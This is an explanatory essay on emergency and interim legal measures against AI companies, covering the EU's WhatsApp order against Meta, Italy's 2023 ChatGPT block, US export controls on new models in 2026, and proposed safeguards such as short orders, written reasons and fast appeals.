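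Judge Richard Posner expressed the balance of harms as a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). A judge should grant the order if

*P* × *A* > (1 − *P*) × *B*

*P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *A* is the harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *B* is the harm to the defendant if the judge grants it by mistake. Only harm that the final judgment cannot repair counts. Suppose a messaging service shuts out a chatbot start-up, which would permanently lose customers worth $40 million. An order to keep the start-up on the service would cost the owner $10 million that it could not recover. The order is worthwhile if *P* is above 10/(40 + 10), or 20%. Since *Winter*, a 20% chance of winning is unlikely to be enough, though some appeals courts still accept a weaker case when the plaintiff would lose far more than the defendant.

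US judges normally make a private plaintiff put up money before a preliminary injunction takes effect, to compensate the defendant if the order proves wrong, but the federal government is exempt. In the EU, a company can get damages from the Commission only for a sufficiently serious breach of EU law, so the company's main protection is a court that can quickly suspend the Commission's order.

In 2001, the European Commission issued an interim order requiring IMS Health, which sold data on drug sales in Germany, to license its copyrighted map of sales districts to competitors. Within a few months, the EU's lower court suspended the order because the legal reasoning was open to serious doubt and the harm was not irreparable. The Commission later withdrew the order, as Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* recounts.

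The Commission did not impose interim measures again until 2019, when it told the chipmaker Broadcom to stop applying exclusivity clauses in contracts with six customers. Broadcom settled about a year later and gave up such clauses for seven years, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* (2026).

### Rival AI assistants on WhatsApp

Meta provides an interface for businesses to connect their systems to WhatsApp, and AI companies could use it to offer assistants such as ChatGPT inside the app. On October 15, 2025, Meta banned general-purpose assistants from the interface, immediately for new providers and from January 15, 2026, for existing ones. The ban would leave Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, as the only one in WhatsApp.

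Italy's competition authority, AGCM, was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. In November 2025 it expanded the investigation to cover Meta's new terms, which banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the terms (AGCM, *The Italian Competition Authority orders Meta to suspend the terms*, 2025). Meta complied by letting rival assistants use WhatsApp in Italy for a fee. Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January 2026, but a federal court soon suspended it, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*.

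The Commission opened its own investigation after complaints from several developers, including the American company behind the assistant Poke and the French start-up Agentik (The News International's *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026). In February it told Meta it intended to impose interim measures everywhere except Italy. Meta lifted the ban on March 4 but introduced a fee that the Commission considered high enough to have the same effect. The Commission then had to send Meta a second set of objections, which also covered Italy. In May, Meta offered a month of free access (Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*).

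On June 9, the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 15, according to its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its yearly sales.

| | Italy | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Began examining the ban | November 25, 2025 | December 4, 2025 |
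| Interim order | December 22, 2025 | June 9, 2026 |
| Time taken | 27 days | 187 days |
| What Meta had to do | Suspend the new terms | Restore the old terms, free of charge |
| Latest outcome | Closed in June 2026, after the Commission took over | Investigation continues; Meta has appealed |

Norton Rose Fulbright attributes the Commission's slower pace to its procedure. Before imposing an interim measure, the Commission gives the company access to the file, time to reply in writing and an oral hearing, much as it would before a final decision. In 2025 it consulted on allowing interim measures without a full hearing, which Paul Weiss considered a significant change. ICLE, a research center that is often skeptical of antitrust intervention, argued against relaxing the test for interim measures or the procedure.

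The Italian order let Meta replace the ban with a fee. The Commission's longer procedure gave it time to see that response, so by June it could rule it out. But by then, rival assistants had been shut out or priced out in most of Europe for almost five months.

Meta complained that the order lets "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free, according to *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026). The objection is reasonable, because the Commission justified the urgency largely by the danger to smaller companies. The Commission could have limited free access to those companies or set a lower fee, but then it would have had to decide which companies were small or what fee was fair. Returning to the old terms avoided both questions. Another option was to record the fees and let Meta collect them if it won the case. That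 would have reduced the harm from a mistaken order, though a start-up might have been afraid to take on the debt.

The old terms may also lose their value. If Meta gives its own assistant a new function in WhatsApp, such as making payments, an order to restore the 2025 terms presumably does not entitle rivals to the same function.

The Commission's full antitrust cases took about four years on average in the 2010s, so an order after six months was quick. But Ribera (2026) explained in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the order can last until June 2029. Some of the assistants whose providers complained may have succeeded or failed by then, so the final decision might matter mainly as a precedent and as grounds for a fine.

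Meta appealed in August 2026, according to its law firm Slaughter and May, and the court had not announced a ruling by early December. The order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it. The Commission published the full decision in October, rejecting Meta's argument that rivals did not need WhatsApp (MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). In the main case, the Commission will have to meet a higher standard of proof to show that rivals need WhatsApp.

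### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT four months after its release. On March 20, 2023, a fault exposed some users' personal data. Ten days later, the Garante's president issued an urgent order that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users from the service. The president can issue such an order alone, but it loses its effect retroactively unless the Garante's board confirms it within 30 days.

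The Garante objected that OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data, had no sufficient legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. On April 11, the Garante offered to suspend the block if OpenAI met a list of conditions by April 30 (Garante, *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023).

ChatGPT returned on April 28, two days early (Blitz Quotidiano's *ChatGpt è tornata di nuovo disponibile in Italia*). OpenAI had expanded its privacy policy, shown it to people before they signed up, and added a form that let anyone object to the use of their data. It made these changes throughout Europe, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

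The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky estimated that the block reduced the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a platform for sharing code, by about half in the first two working days. Output then recovered, and more people used tools that get around such blocks. The Garante therefore had less control over ChatGPT's use in Italy than its order suggested.

The full investigation took much longer. On November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had not been open enough with users (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024)). It also faulted OpenAI for not reporting the March 2023 breach to the Garante.

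A court in Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. According to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), the court ruled that the Garante lacked jurisdiction, without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under EU data protection law, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI's European operations have been based in Ireland since February 2024. When the Garante blocked ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI had no such base, so any national authority could act. The objection to jurisdiction would have been much weaker against a fine issued in 2023.

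| | Urgent order | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Time | ChatGPT was back in 29 days | 19 months from the block to the decision |
| Effect on OpenAI | Better privacy notices and a form for objections, across Europe | None that lasted |
| Legal result | No decision on whether the training was lawful | Found the training unlawful, but a court annulled the decision |

The order worked because OpenAI could make the changes in a few weeks and wanted its Italian users back. It would probably have achieved less if the Garante had demanded that OpenAI remove Italians' data from a trained model, which nobody knew how to do reliably. The order therefore left the most important question, whether companies may train models on personal data in this way, for the full investigation. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (Cross-Border Data Forum, 2026) describes the fine as the only final decision on generative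 AI under the EU's data protection regulation, so the fine's annulment left other developers without an answer too.

### US restrictions on new models in June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. It set up a "voluntary framework" for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft said 90 days, according to the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing. Just Security argues that the president could not have created a licensing system without authority from an existing or new statute.

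On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used an existing export statute to impose controls on both models, citing national security. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that sells a chatbot to the public usually does not know its customers' nationalities, so a ban on foreign users can easily become a ban on release. Anthropic suspended access to both models and restored it on July 1.

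Two weeks after the ban, under pressure from the administration, OpenAI said it would initially release GPT-5.6 only to organizations the government had vetted. It objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" (quoted in RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026). The government lifted the restrictions on both companies within weeks, after informal negotiations (Ramzanali and Lenhart, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, 2026).

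In October 2026, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that the administration's framework for AI models amounts to licensing in practice. Officially, developers need no permission to release a model, but one developer had to withdraw two models and another limited a release at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise calls the framework voluntary "in name only".

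The administration says that participation is voluntary and that it acted against Anthropic for national security reasons. It reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it, and in early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information.

The critics have the better argument about how a developer would see this, because after June 12 a company could hardly treat a government request to delay a model as optional. But under a licensing system, applicants usually know what they must show and when they will get an answer. Without published terms, a developer carries the burden of a license without that predictability. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the arrangement an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

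### Using an old law for a new purpose

An old law is available immediately, and courts have already settled many questions about it. Export controls also let the government act unusually fast, because Congress exempted most decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from public comment and the usual court review. The Commerce Department can restrict a product by writing to a single company, as it has done with AI chips.

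The same exemptions make mistakes harder to correct. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who find that this kind of presidential regulation is less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute or ordinary agency rules. Ramzanali and Lenhart compare the practice to "technical debt", the programmers' term for shortcuts that make every later change harder.

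The old law may also address the wrong problem, because export controls govern who receives a technology. If Fable 5 was dangerous because it could help people hack into computers, it was dangerous in the hands of Americans too. Export law was a much better fit if the worry was that foreign governments would use it.

Some old laws fit new technology well. The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022 to regulate the largest technology platforms, allows interim measures, but Steptoe points out that none of its specific duties covered the WhatsApp ban. For example, the Act requires Meta to open WhatsApp to competing messaging services, but not to AI assistants. The Commission relied instead on the rule against abusing a dominant position, which dates from 1957. That rule applies when a powerful company unlawfully shuts out competitors, which is what the complaints alleged.

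Private groups can use old laws too. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, as Claims Journal reported that month. They want the court to use California's laws against unfair business practices to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity. The suit may take years to reach a final decision.

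A preliminary injunction would be hard to get. Suppose a judge thought the nonprofits had a 1% chance of being right, and that the disaster they want to prevent would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss would be $100 billion, so Posner's formula would support an order even if a mistaken one cost the companies $50 billion. But *Winter* requires harm that is likely, not merely possible, and California courts also consider the plaintiff's chance of winning. The nonprofits would also normally have to post security, and they could not cover losses on that scale. Courts are therefore poorly placed to act early against unlikely catastrophes unless a statute directs them to.

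### Safeguards for fast decisions

An authority that acts quickly has less evidence and will make more mistakes, so its first order should be short. Suppose a mistaken order costs a company $1 million a day, and 40% of urgent orders are mistaken. The expected cost of error for a three-year order is then $438 million. If a hearing after 14 days ends three-quarters of the mistaken orders, the expected cost falls to about $114 million. The hearing may also end some justified orders, and the judge should weigh that harm.

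A US judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days and can be extended once for the same length. A longer order requires a hearing. An emergency order on AI could similarly last 14 days on an official's own authority and up to 90 more after the official hears the developer. The ban on Anthropic's models lasted 19 days, so under this rule the government would have had to justify it once.

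The authority should also give written reasons from the start. The developer needs them to fix the problem, and its competitors need them to avoid repeating it. The Garante's list of conditions let OpenAI restore ChatGPT within weeks. Security agencies may have good reason to keep details of a dangerous capability secret, but they can publish a summary and show the rest to a judge.

An appeal is useful only if the court can rule before the order expires. A judge could have, say, 10 days to decide whether to suspend a 90-day order. Few judges could assess a model's hacking ability in that time, so the short deadline would favor the authority in technical cases. The court would therefore need its own expert.

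Finally, the authority should have to replace an emergency order with a lasting rule. Under US workplace safety law, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration can issue an emergency standard without public comment if workers face grave danger, but it is supposed to issue a permanent one within six months. It used this power in June 2021 to protect healthcare workers from COVID-19. It missed the deadline, withdrew most of the standard that December, and abandoned the permanent version in January 2025.

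An agency whose standards take more than seven years on average could not realistically finish one in six months. Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, proposes default rules that take effect automatically when an agency misses a deadline, like those Congress set for hazardous waste. An AI law could give the agency a year and, if it misses that deadline, require developers to keep any model with the dangerous capability isolated until the agency acts. Developers would then have a reason to help the agency finish on time. But the agency's delays would also hurt them, so the law should let a court exempt a model that the developer can show is safe.
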